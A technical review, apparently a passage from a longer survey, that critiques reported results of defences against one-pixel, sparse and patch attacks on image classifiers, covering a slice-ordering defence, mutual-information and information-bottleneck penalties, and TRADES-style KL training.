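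The clean CIFAR-100 results are much harder to accept. The undefended EfficientNet-B0 scores 96.8%, and the version ordered by mutual information scores 98%, higher than the same method's 96.3% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. Shahriar (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices*, trained EfficientNet-B0 on both datasets under one protocol and got 97.35% on CIFAR-10 but only 86.13% on CIFAR-100, even with the advantage of starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

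Other benchmark results are consistent with Shahriar's. *EfficientNet*, the paper that introduced this family of networks, reports 91.7% on CIFAR-100, a record at the time. The best of the twelve fine-tuned networks in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), which include ResNet-50 and Inception v3, reached 87.6%.

One possible explanation is that the CIFAR-100 column counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable. Shahriar measured 97.29% for EfficientNet-B0 by that standard, close to the 96.8% reported for the undefended network. The slice-ordering paper doesn't mention using this standard. If it did, its CIFAR-100 results under attack are also inflated and are not comparable with the results on the other two datasets.

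The undefended ImageNet result is suspicious in the other direction. The clean accuracy of 78.3% is reasonable, since *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reported 77.1% for the same network. But changing one pixel supposedly cuts this to 12.4%, so the attack must have succeeded on about 84% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Su and colleagues managed 16% with one pixel against the much older AlexNet. *Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) reported that the same kind of attack with five pixels succeeded on 47.7% of the images correctly classified by a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The paper's own stronger attack reached 94.5%, but it changed about 29 pixels on average.

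The networks differ (EfficientNet and ResNet50), and Ponponi and colleagues ran their five-pixel search with a smaller population and fewer generations than Su and colleagues used. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why one pixel would do so much more damage than five. Shrinking the ImageNet images would make each pixel matter more, but it would normally also lower clean accuracy. If the figure for the undefended network is too low, the 57-point gain from mutual information on ImageNet is too large.

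### Figures that contradict each other

Besides accuracy, Ghebrechristos and Alaghband report a defence success rate, the percentage of attacks that fail. For patches covering at least 5% of the image, they give these rates:

| Measure and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, EfficientNet | 91.3 | 80.5 | not given |
| Mutual information, ResNet | 95.6 | 95.43 | 89.1 |
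| PSNR, Inception | 96.12 | 94.3 | 83.2 |

The journal paper adds two attacks, one using natural-looking patches, such as flowers, and the other making subtle distortions in small areas. For both, all eight success rates match those for ordinary patches to the last decimal. Three different attacks would not produce identical results on three networks. The conference paper reports these eight numbers for ordinary patches only, so the two new tables in the journal paper most likely contain placeholders copied from it. Another table, meant to show accuracy under the two added attacks, has clean accuracies, but its columns for accuracy under attack are empty. The journal paper therefore contains no usable evidence about either added attack.

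Two of the patch success rates, 91.3% for EfficientNet with entropy and 96.12% for Inception with PSNR, are also identical to the same networks' one-pixel accuracies with mutual information. This could be a coincidence, but the patch results for EfficientNet are also inconsistent with each other. With entropy, the toaster patch reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94% to 79%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 84%. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding rate is 61%, far below the reported 80.5%. The success rates cover four stickers and the accuracy figures only one, so they need not match exactly, but a gap of nearly 20 points seems too large for the choice of sticker to explain.

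The one-pixel results for VGG have a similar problem. The defended network reportedly classifies 98.6% of attacked images correctly, yet its AUC under the same attack is 0.69. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a classifier's scores separate right classes from wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A network that is right 98.6% of the time should have an AUC close to 1. In the tests by Arvidsson and colleagues, even the weakest network, with an accuracy of only 49%, had an AUC of 0.83.

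The comparisons with rival defences are also weak evidence. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband took the rivals' results from the original publications instead of rerunning them, so the attacks, and often the networks, differ. They also misreport some of the margins. Against one-pixel attacks, the defended VGG scores 98.6% and a method that repairs suspicious pixels before classification scores 97.8%, but they give the difference as 1.2 points instead of 0.8. They also say that a success rate of 83.2% against patch attacks on ImageNet surpasses a rival's 86.8%.

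### What it costs

The deeper kernels roughly triple the number of weights in EfficientNet and ResNet50. InceptionV3 grows almost as much, from 23.9 to 68.1 million. The text gives an increase of about 20 million for VGG, but the counts in the table differ by almost 40 million.

Even the larger counts may be too low for some of the experiments, because the kernels grow with the number of slices. Roughly tripling the number of weights is about right for CIFAR images, which have four slices each. But an ImageNet picture at the usual 224×224 pixels contains 196 slices of 16×16, and kernels that deep would give even EfficientNet hundreds of millions of weights. Ghebrechristos and Alaghband may have used larger slices for ImageNet. Their timing test used 16 slices per picture, which would make each one 56×56 pixels, but they don't give the slice size used for the ImageNet accuracy figures.

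The defence's extra running time is uncertain. The text gives an average of around 6 milliseconds per inference across three networks, about 80 times the figure in the timing table. There, VGG rises from 0.12 to 0.23 milliseconds, ResNet from 0.14 to 0.18 and Inception from 0.09 to 0.16, an average increase of 0.07 milliseconds. Training takes hours to days longer than usual, depending on the dataset. The defence is supposed to spare users the heavy computation of adversarial training, but neither paper compares the two methods' training times.

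Protection also weakens when an attack crosses into a second slice, as even small patches often do. An 8×8 patch covers 6% of a CIFAR image and can occupy 625 positions, of which only 324 lie entirely within one 16×16 slice. A patch covering a quarter of the image is the size of a slice, but it fits inside one in only 4 of its 289 possible positions. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch can usually avoid those four.

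### Missing details and the lack of replication

Neither paper gives the settings of the one-pixel search, such as how many candidates it tried or for how long. They also don't make clear whether the search started afresh against each defended network or reused pixels that had fooled an undefended one. This could make a large difference, because a simple filter can look like a strong defence when the attack isn't adapted to it. Arvidsson and colleagues found damaging pixels on an ordinary VGG16, then blurred the attacked images with a median filter without letting the attacker respond. Accuracy rose from 28.8% to 65.2%, although this leaves out any correct answers that the filter itself spoiled.

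Thin reporting is common in this field. Morshed and colleagues assessed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and defences and found uneven methods, narrow datasets and inconsistent evaluation metrics. These weaknesses make independent replication more important, but nobody appears to have replicated the slice-ordering results or published a reply to them. Neither paper links to its code.

A basic check on CIFAR-10 would not take much computing time. Arvidsson and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack in about 14 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card, which is roughly four hours for 1,000 images. Most of the computing time would go to training several copies of two networks, one with sorted slices and one with the slices in their original order.

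## What does penalising mutual information achieve?

Adding a mutual information penalty to the loss has made image classifiers slightly more robust to dense attacks, mostly when combined with adversarial training. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a penalty against one-pixel, N-pixel or patch attacks on images. There is little theoretical reason to expect much protection against these attacks, because mutual information is an average and a localised attacker needs only one weak point.

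Unlike the slice-ordering defence, these penalties measure mutual information on a network's features or outputs, not on pixel values.

### Three objectives

Let X be an image, Y its label, δ the attacker's change, Z the network's internal features, and Ŷ the network's output for the attacked image X + δ.

The information bottleneck limits what the features retain about the image. Training looks for features that solve

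$$\min_Z\; -I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X),$$

where β sets the price of keeping information. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits, and a photograph contains far more than that. The hope is that a network forced to discard most of the image will discard the attacker's change too.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues object that the output for an attacked image depends on both the natural content and the perturbation. They call I(X;Ŷ) the natural mutual information and I(δ;Ŷ) the adversarial mutual information, and train the network to raise the first and lower the second.

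Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, penalise only the adversarial part. Their basic objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,X+\delta)+\lambda\,I(\delta;\hat Y)\big],$$

so the output should reveal as little as possible about which perturbation the attacker used.

The split into natural and adversarial parts comes from an identity that Zhou and colleagues prove:

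$$I(X+\delta;\hat Y)=I(X;\hat Y)+I(\delta;\hat Y)-I(X;\delta;\hat Y)+H(\hat Y|X,\delta)-H(\hat Y|X+\delta).$$

The three-variable term is the information about the output that the image and the perturbation share. Zhou and colleagues assume that this term is small and that the two conditional entropies nearly cancel, which leaves the sum of the natural and adversarial parts. Darabi and colleagues use the same approximation.

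The assumption about the shared term is doubtful, because an attacker computes the perturbation from the image. If the attack makes no random choices, the image determines the perturbation, so the perturbation contains no information about the output that isn't already in the image. The shared term then equals the entire adversarial mutual information, and dropping it counts that information twice. Many attacks start from a random point, which weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it.

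### How to estimate mutual information

Training has to rely on an estimate of these quantities. The best-known estimator is *MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which rewrites mutual information as a search over scoring functions T:

$$I(X;Y)=\sup_T\;\mathbb E_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)]-\ln\mathbb E_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big].$$

A small neural network serves as T. The program uses T to score real pairs, such as images with their own outputs, and mismatched pairs made by shuffling the outputs. It then puts both sets of scores into the formula and adjusts T to make the result as large as possible.

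Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of it, so their true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Let T give a score of a to matching pairs and 0 to the others. All real pairs match, but only half of the shuffled ones do, so the estimate is a − ln((eᵃ + 1)/2). This is 0 for a = 0, 0.38 for a = 1 and 0.64 for a = 3, and it approaches 0.69 as a grows. A poorly trained T therefore underestimates the mutual information. *ML-PWS* (2025) explains that, sampling error aside, no T can overestimate it.

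Such a lower bound is useful for increasing mutual information, because a high estimate means that the true value is also high. It is less reliable as a penalty, because the classifier can lower the estimate by producing outputs that T scores badly, without reducing the true mutual information. Retraining T alongside the classifier helps, but doesn't guarantee that the true value falls.

The estimates are also noisy. *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022) describes several later estimators designed to reduce MINE's large variance. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) notes that T must be flexible to come close to the true value, but a flexible T needs more data to keep the sampling error down.

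Zhou and colleagues use an estimator related to MINE that compares the output with local parts of the image. They change its training so that the natural estimator learns to score clean images high and attacked images low, while the adversarial estimator learns the opposite. This separates clean from attacked images more clearly, but the scores are no longer strictly estimates of mutual information. Both estimators stay fixed while the classifier changes.

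Bottleneck methods usually avoid MINE. The variational information bottleneck makes the features random. For each image, the network produces a normal distribution for every feature and draws a value from it. The penalty is the average KL divergence of these distributions from a fixed reference distribution. This is an upper bound on I(Z;X), so keeping it low also keeps I(Z;X) low.

Other methods replace mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of N images it is

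$$\text{HSIC}=\frac1{N^2}\,\text{tr}(K_xHK_zH),$$

where K_x holds the similarity of every pair of images, K_z holds the similarity of their features, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when images that resemble each other also have similar features. It measures dependence, but it is neither an estimate of mutual information nor a bound on it.

Penalising HSIC does not always reduce it. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured HSIC in face-recognition networks trained with BiDO, a privacy defence that penalises HSIC between the images and the features. In the first layer they measured, HSIC was 73.7 with BiDO's standard settings and 71.7 with no defence. A different penalty weight reduced it to 2.2. A paper that reports only accuracy therefore does not show whether its penalty changed the quantity it penalises.

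### Does less mutual information mean fewer errors?

Darabi and colleagues justify their penalty with Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their KL divergence is small. It uses the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)} .$$

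They take P to be the distribution of outputs under one particular perturbation and Q to be the distribution of outputs averaged over all perturbations. The KL divergence of P from Q, averaged over perturbations, is exactly I(δ;Ŷ). Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_\delta[\text{TV}]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 I(\delta;\hat Y)} .$$

The argument is sound up to this point. Darabi and colleagues then say that the error rate rises, compared with clean images, by at most the total variation distance. But that distance compares the outputs under one perturbation with the outputs averaged over perturbations, and does not involve the clean outputs.

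Mutual information can be zero even when an attack causes many errors. Suppose every perturbation makes the network output "toaster", whatever the image. The output then doesn't depend on which perturbation the attacker chose, so the mutual information is zero and the supposed bound implies no extra errors. Yet the network misclassifies every attacked image except those of toasters. The prediction loss on attacked images would be very high for such a network, so the complete objective would not favour it, but that protection comes from training on attacked images, not from the mutual information penalty.

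The mutual information term can also penalise correct predictions. A perturbation tailored to an image may reveal the image's class, since an attack on a ship looks different from an attack on a dog. If the perturbation always identifies the class, and there are ten equally common classes, a classifier that makes no errors under attack has an adversarial mutual information of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the highest possible value.

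Even the sound part of the argument is weak unless the mutual information is tiny. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is trivial once the mutual information reaches 2 nats. At 1 nat, it allows an average shift of 71 percentage points. To limit the average shift to 5 points, the mutual information must fall to 0.005 nats.

### One weak pixel among 1,024

Suppose an attacker may turn one pixel of a 32×32 image white. At one position this always changes the prediction from "ship" to "truck", and at the other 1,023 it has no effect. If the training program draws positions uniformly at random, the position determines the output, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the output:

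$$-\tfrac{1}{1024}\ln\tfrac{1}{1024}-\tfrac{1023}{1024}\ln\tfrac{1023}{1024}\approx 0.0077\text{ nats}.$$

The mutual information is already close to zero, so a penalty can barely reduce it. But an attacker who finds the damaging position still succeeds every time. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of damaging positions.

| Damaging positions | Errors at a random position | Mutual information (nats) | Darabi and colleagues' limit on the rise in errors | Success of an attacker who tries every position |
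|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0077 | 6.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 16.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 0.320 | 40.0% | 100% |
| 512 | 50% | 0.693 | 58.9% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Reducing the number of damaging positions from 512 to one cuts the mutual information by 99% and lengthens the attacker's search, but doesn't change the outcome. In the last row, every position is damaging and the mutual information is zero again.

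Mutual information is also hard to estimate. With 128 random positions in a batch, about 88% of batches would miss the damaging one, so MINE would have nothing to detect in them.

Darabi and colleagues perturb only the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive, rather than sampling uniformly. This should make damaging positions turn up more often, but it does not fix the measure. A perfect attacker would choose the damaging position every time, so the position would have no entropy and its mutual information with the output would be zero.

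The information bottleneck has a different weakness. Its objective measures how much information the features keep, but not how many pixels an attacker would have to change to alter that information. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of ships and dogs, with the top-left pixel white for every ship and black for every dog. A network that reads only this pixel keeps one bit about the image, which is enough to give the label. No network can identify the label with less, so this one is an optimal solution to the bottleneck problem, yet changing that pixel can flip its prediction. A network that recognises the shapes and keeps only its one-bit decision achieves the same objective value.

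Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found a related weakness in a toy problem with two input numbers. The sign of the first number always gives the label, and its size runs up to 10. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. An ideal bottleneck would use only the first number, whose sign is more reliable and harder to change. The variational bottleneck they trained also used the second number, so adding or subtracting 1 from it was enough to cause errors.

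### What bottleneck training has achieved

Earlier researchers reported that bottleneck networks could match or beat adversarially trained ones against dense attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues repeated such tests with stronger dense attacks and concluded that the original attacks had been too weak.

Their first experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing. The bottleneck networks did better, so their gradients must have been misleading the attack. With a smaller limit of 0.2, a 40-step attack reduced robust accuracy to zero when given enough random restarts.

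On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy under a common 20-step attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network, but a stronger combination of attacks reduced their accuracy to zero. Under the same combination, the accuracy of bottleneck networks varied widely with the random seed used in training, and the best kept 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues said their experiments did not establish whether the bottleneck gives any real gain over no defence.

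Xu (2025), in *No Time to Spare*, a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, describes a bottleneck penalty that first appeared in *IB-RAR* (2023). It applies to several layers at once:

$$L+\alpha\sum_l I(X;T_l)-\beta\sum_l I(Y;T_l),$$

where T_l is the output of layer l and HSIC takes the place of mutual information. The method also measures how strongly each feature channel in the last convolutional layer depends on the label, and switches off the lowest 5%.

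Xu trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 without any attacked images and removed parts of the method in turn. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a dense attack that takes repeated small steps up the gradient. It ran for 10 steps with a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 90.0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty on information about the image only | 41.7 | 0.2 |
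| Reward for information about the label only | 91.5 | 0.1 |
| Both terms | 92.0 | 12.4 |
| Both terms and the channel filter | 91.5 | 35.9 |

Compression alone gave no robustness and severely reduced clean accuracy. Most of the reported gain appeared only when Xu added the channel filter. The gain also depended heavily on the network. With the full method, ResNet-18 kept only 5.4% accuracy under the same attack.

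VGG-16 had 35.9% accuracy under attack when Xu applied the penalty only to the last convolutional block and the first two fully connected layers, but 25.6% when Xu applied it to all layers. Xu suggests that the early layers still carry too much noise for the measurement to be useful.

Xu then let the attacker use the defence's own loss, including the information terms. This adaptive attack cut the 35.9% to 15.4% in 10 steps. With 100 steps the figure was 22.6%, although a longer attack should do at least as well as a shorter one. The attack evidently did not find the worst perturbations reliably, so 15.4% may still overstate the defence's robustness.

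The method gave a smaller but steadier gain when added to adversarial training. It raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 from 42.0% to 44.6% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, and the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one. The average gain was 2.66 percentage points across three networks, three kinds of adversarial training and five dense attacks.

The thesis also includes MIMIR, a pretraining method for vision transformers. MIMIR hides three quarters of an attacked image and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the rest. It adds a penalty of λ times the HSIC between the attacked image and the features, which is meant to filter out the perturbation. After pretraining, the network goes through ordinary adversarial training.

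In a test on a small transformer with CIFAR-10, pretraining on clean images gave 42.3% accuracy under PGD. Pretraining on attacked images without the penalty raised this to 46.3%, and adding the penalty at its best setting raised it to 47.6%. Attacked images account for about three quarters of the improvement. Xu tried two measures of dependence at three values of λ each, and only two of the six combinations beat the version with no penalty. The strongest HSIC penalty lowered accuracy under attack to 43.2%.

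The best setting was λ = 0.00001. With the formula and similarity function in the thesis, HSIC cannot exceed 1, so the penalty would add at most 0.00001 to the loss. Unless the code scales HSIC differently, a term that small is unlikely to have caused a gain of 1.3 points. The adaptive test has the same problem. The attacker tried to increase the penalised quantity as well as the classification loss, but if the attacker used the same λ, the extra term barely changed the attack. A larger transformer correctly classified 56.3% of images under this attack and 56.6% under ordinary PGD.

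MIMIR's theoretical argument does not show that low mutual information leads to correct labels. Xu shows that low mutual information between the attacked image and the features forces the reconstructed image to get a different label from the attacked one. With ten equally common labels, the two labels differ more than half the time if the mutual information is below 0.74 bits. But a label that differs from the attacker's choice need not be correct. At zero bits, the reconstruction contains no information about the attacked image, and its label is no better than a guess.

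*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) adapts the information bottleneck to datasets with wrong labels and argues that the new version inherits the adversarial robustness of earlier bottleneck methods, which Korshunova and colleagues had questioned. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies a related objective to networks that communicate in pulses.

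Some methods are named after the information bottleneck but replace its mutual information terms with other losses. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) builds on one such method, in which a small network imitates a larger, adversarially trained one. The loss replaces I(Z;Y) with a comparison between the small network's outputs and the larger network's soft labels, and I(Z;X) with the squared difference between the two networks' features. Takahashi and colleagues add a second large network, trained only on clean images.

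On CIFAR-10, copying the features of both large networks raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the dense counterpart of sAA, rose from 51.8% to 51.9%. Neither gain is evidence about penalising mutual information.

Compressing features may even make a network less robust. Besides BiDO, Torp and colleagues tested a privacy defence called MID, which penalises the mutual information between training images and internal features, much as the bottleneck does. Both defences made it harder to reconstruct faces from a trained network, but also made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Across the defences they examined, each percentage point of reduced leakage went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation. Torp and colleagues attribute this to the defences pushing networks towards features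 that predict the class well but that a small change can flip. The result contradicts the idea that a network is automatically safer if it keeps less information about its input. It does not show that every bottleneck does harm, because these networks were tuned for privacy and had no adversarial training to counteract the effect.

### What separating natural from adversarial information adds

Zhou and colleagues always add their penalty to the adversarial training loss, and they apply it only to images that the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. The penalty favours high natural scores, low adversarial scores, and similar scores for each image with and without the attack.

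They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and with two variants of it, TRADES and MART. These are the results in the corrected version of the paper for dense attacks of up to 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.39 | 42.38 | 39.01 |
| with the information terms | 83.41 | 44.79 | 39.26 |
| TRADES | 80.70 | 46.29 | 42.71 |
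| with the information terms | 80.67 | 47.53 | 43.39 |
| MART | 78.21 | 50.23 | 43.96 |
| with the information terms | 78.38 | 51.69 | 44.42 |

The penalty does not reduce clean accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. It raises accuracy against PGD by 1.2 to 2.4 points. (The paper's text gives the largest gain as 5.69%, which is the relative increase from 42.38 to 44.79.) Most of this improvement seems to disappear under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the gains are 0.25 to 0.68 points, less than the standard deviation that Zhou and colleagues report for each network trained with the penalty.

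The results are better against ℓ2 attacks, which are also dense. In classifiers trained on these attacks, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.96% to 34.48% under one such attack, CW, and from 29.34% to 32.41% under another, DDN. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about one percentage point.

One comparison does support treating natural and adversarial information separately. Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that increases the total mutual information between the attacked image and the output. It scored 36.05% under AutoAttack, about three points below adversarial training with no information term. Rewarding any dependence on the input, including the perturbation, seems to have reduced robustness.

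### Point clouds, forgetting and the curriculum

The closest test to a localised pixel attack comes from 3D vision. Darabi and colleagues work with point clouds, the sets of positions that a laser scanner measures. One of their eleven attacks adds points to the cloud and another removes them, so the attacker can change part of the input substantially and leave the rest alone. Most of the other attacks shift existing points slightly, which makes them closer to dense attacks.

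The attacks only loosely resemble pixel attacks. Adding a point leaves every real measurement in place, whereas changing a pixel erases its original value. Darabi and colleagues also don't say how many points their attacks add or remove, so there is no equivalent of a pixel budget.

Darabi and colleagues' simplest version combined adversarial training with the MINE-based penalty. During training, the networks lost accuracy they had already gained, which they call catastrophic forgetting. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. A network has to respond to its input to predict well, but the penalty discourages it from responding to changes.

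They dealt with this by adding a curriculum. A small extra network, the curriculum advisor, sets a pacing value η between 0 and 1 that controls the weight of both the attacked examples and the penalty. Leaving aside one further term, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta,X)+\eta(t)\Big[\max_\delta L(\theta,X+\delta)+\lambda\,I(\delta;\hat Y)\Big].$$

The penalty starts weak and grows stronger during training. The advisor bases η on statistics of the estimated natural and adversarial information, including their mean, variance, skewness and entropy. Unlike the batch syllabus in the slice-ordering defence, this curriculum changes the loss, so it can affect the final weights.

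The loss also contains a maximum over δ, which is a search for the worst perturbation. The complete method therefore still searches explicitly for adversarial examples, although Darabi and colleagues present their approach as a way to avoid doing so. This search is the part of the loss that could find a single weak point, provided it covers localised attacks.

The term left out of the formula is an entropy regulariser, which is supposed to stop training from concentrating on examples with low mutual information. It is proportional to

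$$(1-f_{\text{low}})\,e^{-\beta H},$$

where f_low is the share of low-information examples and H is the entropy of the estimated adversarial information across examples. The exponential factor falls as the values become more varied, so minimising it encourages variety, as intended. The other factor falls as low-information examples become more common, so it rewards the concentration that the regulariser is meant to prevent. The full expression includes a further function of f_low that might correct this, but the paper doesn't define it.

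On ModelNet40, a set of 3D models in 40 classes, the defence worked well against attacks that add or remove points. When the attacker added points, the PointNet network's accuracy was 71.8% without a defence, 83.4% with an earlier method that trains on several kinds of attack, and 87.2% with the new method. When the attacker removed points, the figures were 59.6%, 77.6% and 84.8%. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Against an attack called L3A, however, PointNet scored 48.8% with the new method, below the earlier method's 50.3%.

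Darabi and colleagues measured how much each component contributes on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car. The scores below are mean average precision (100 is perfect) for detecting cars with two networks, PointPillars and TED.

| Training | PointPillars, points added | PointPillars, points removed | TED, points added | TED, points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.5 | 56.6 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
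| Adversarial training | 68.8 | 60.6 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| with the information penalty | 70.6 | 65.1 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| with the penalty and the curriculum | 76.9 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 86.0 |

The penalty adds 1.7 to 4.4 points to adversarial training. These gains are the best available evidence that it can help against attacks that change only part of the input, although they are reported without error margins. The curriculum adds a further 1.1 to 9.0 points, and for PointPillars it contributes more than the penalty. Darabi and colleagues did not test the curriculum without the penalty, so introducing attacked examples gradually might have produced much of that gain without mutual information in the loss.

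## What do KL and entropy terms in the loss do when the attacker changes few pixels?

A KL term in the loss can make a classifier much more robust to N-pixel attacks, as long as training also includes a good search for damaging pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, adding a KL term to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under sAA from 36.2% to 61.7%. The true figure for the network trained with the KL term is lower, because patch attacks that change at most 18 pixels reduce its accuracy to 46.7%. Terms that raise the entropy of the classifier's output have worked less well, and some of them make gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier robust.

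TRADES, the best-known loss with a KL term, computes that term on the worst perturbation the training attack can find, so one weak pixel can dominate the penalty. A mutual information penalty averages over perturbations instead.

### Deriving the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error rate under attack into two parts:

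$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share of clean images that it gets right but would misclassify after some allowed change.

Neither error can serve as a training loss. Both are counts, so a slight change in the weights usually leaves them the same and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each with a smooth quantity that limits it from above. With two classes, the network gives a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted class, and the label Y is +1 or −1. If an attack turns X into X′ and flips the prediction, f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs and their product is negative. Let φ be a positive, decreasing function with φ(0) at least 1. Then φ of that product is at least 1 whenever the attack succeeds, so its average cannot be smaller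 than the boundary error. This leads to the objective

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues had dense attacks in mind, but this step works for any set of allowed changes, including those within a pixel budget.

For more than two classes they substitute a loss such as cross-entropy, a step they describe as a heuristic. The usual version, which *SORA* (2026) sets out, is

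$$L(\theta,x)+\beta\,\max_\delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(x)\,\|\,P_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, P_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and β = 1/λ, usually 6 for CIFAR-10. The target in the second term is the network's own prediction on the clean image, not a fixed label, so using cross-entropy there would also penalise the entropy of that prediction and push the network to be more confident.

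### A two-class example

Suppose a picture shows a ship and the only other class is "truck". The table compares three networks on this picture, using natural logarithms.

| Network | "Ship", clean | "Ship", attacked | Clean cross-entropy | KL | TRADES, β = 6 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but fragile | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.551 | 3.41 | 0.92 |
| Cautious but stable | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
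| Wrong but stable | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The KL term ignores the label, so it is zero for the network that is wrong on both the clean and the attacked image. With β = 6, that network has a lower loss than the fragile one, which is right on the clean image. Plain adversarial training gives the fragile network the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the same conflict. Their classifier with no natural error fails under every attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

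Training acts on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For the attacked image, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of class k is

$$q_k-p_k,$$

where p is the clean prediction and q the attacked one. For "ship" in the fragile network this is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so a training step raises the logit. Adversarial training gives a similar value, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. But TRADES also changes the clean prediction, where the derivative is

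$$p_k\Big[\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big].$$

For "ship" this is +0.23, or +1.41 after multiplying by 6, while the clean cross-entropy contributes −0.1. The step therefore lowers the network's confidence in "ship" on the clean picture and raises it on the attacked one.

A small KL divergence gives less protection when the classifier is less confident. A two-class prediction of 0.9 can flip only if the divergence reaches 0.37, but a prediction of 0.6 can flip at 0.02.

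Against dense attacks, raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu adapted both kinds of training to a pixel budget. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, updates the colours of the changed pixels with ordinary gradient steps and chooses their positions separately. It keeps a score for every pixel, moves the scores along the gradient and changes only the N pixels with the highest scores. If the chosen pixels stay the same for several steps and the attack has still not succeeded, it draws new random scores.

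Adversarial training with 20 steps of this attack is called sAT, and sTRADES combines the same attack with the TRADES loss. In sTRADES, the attack maximises cross-entropy, and the KL divergence appears only in the loss used to update the weights. The attack may change more pixels in training than in testing, for example 120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under sAA, with a separate network for each budget. PGD₀ is an older, weaker pixel attack.

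| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD₀ | 85.8 / 15.1 | 83.7 / 5.6 | 77.5 / 2.4 |
| TRADES with PGD₀ | 90.6 / 13.9 | 90.5 / 7.1 | 90.0 / 4.5 |
| sAT | 86.4 / 57.4 | 80.9 / 37.6 | 84.5 / 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 / 71.6 | 90.3 / 63.7 | 89.8 / 61.7 |

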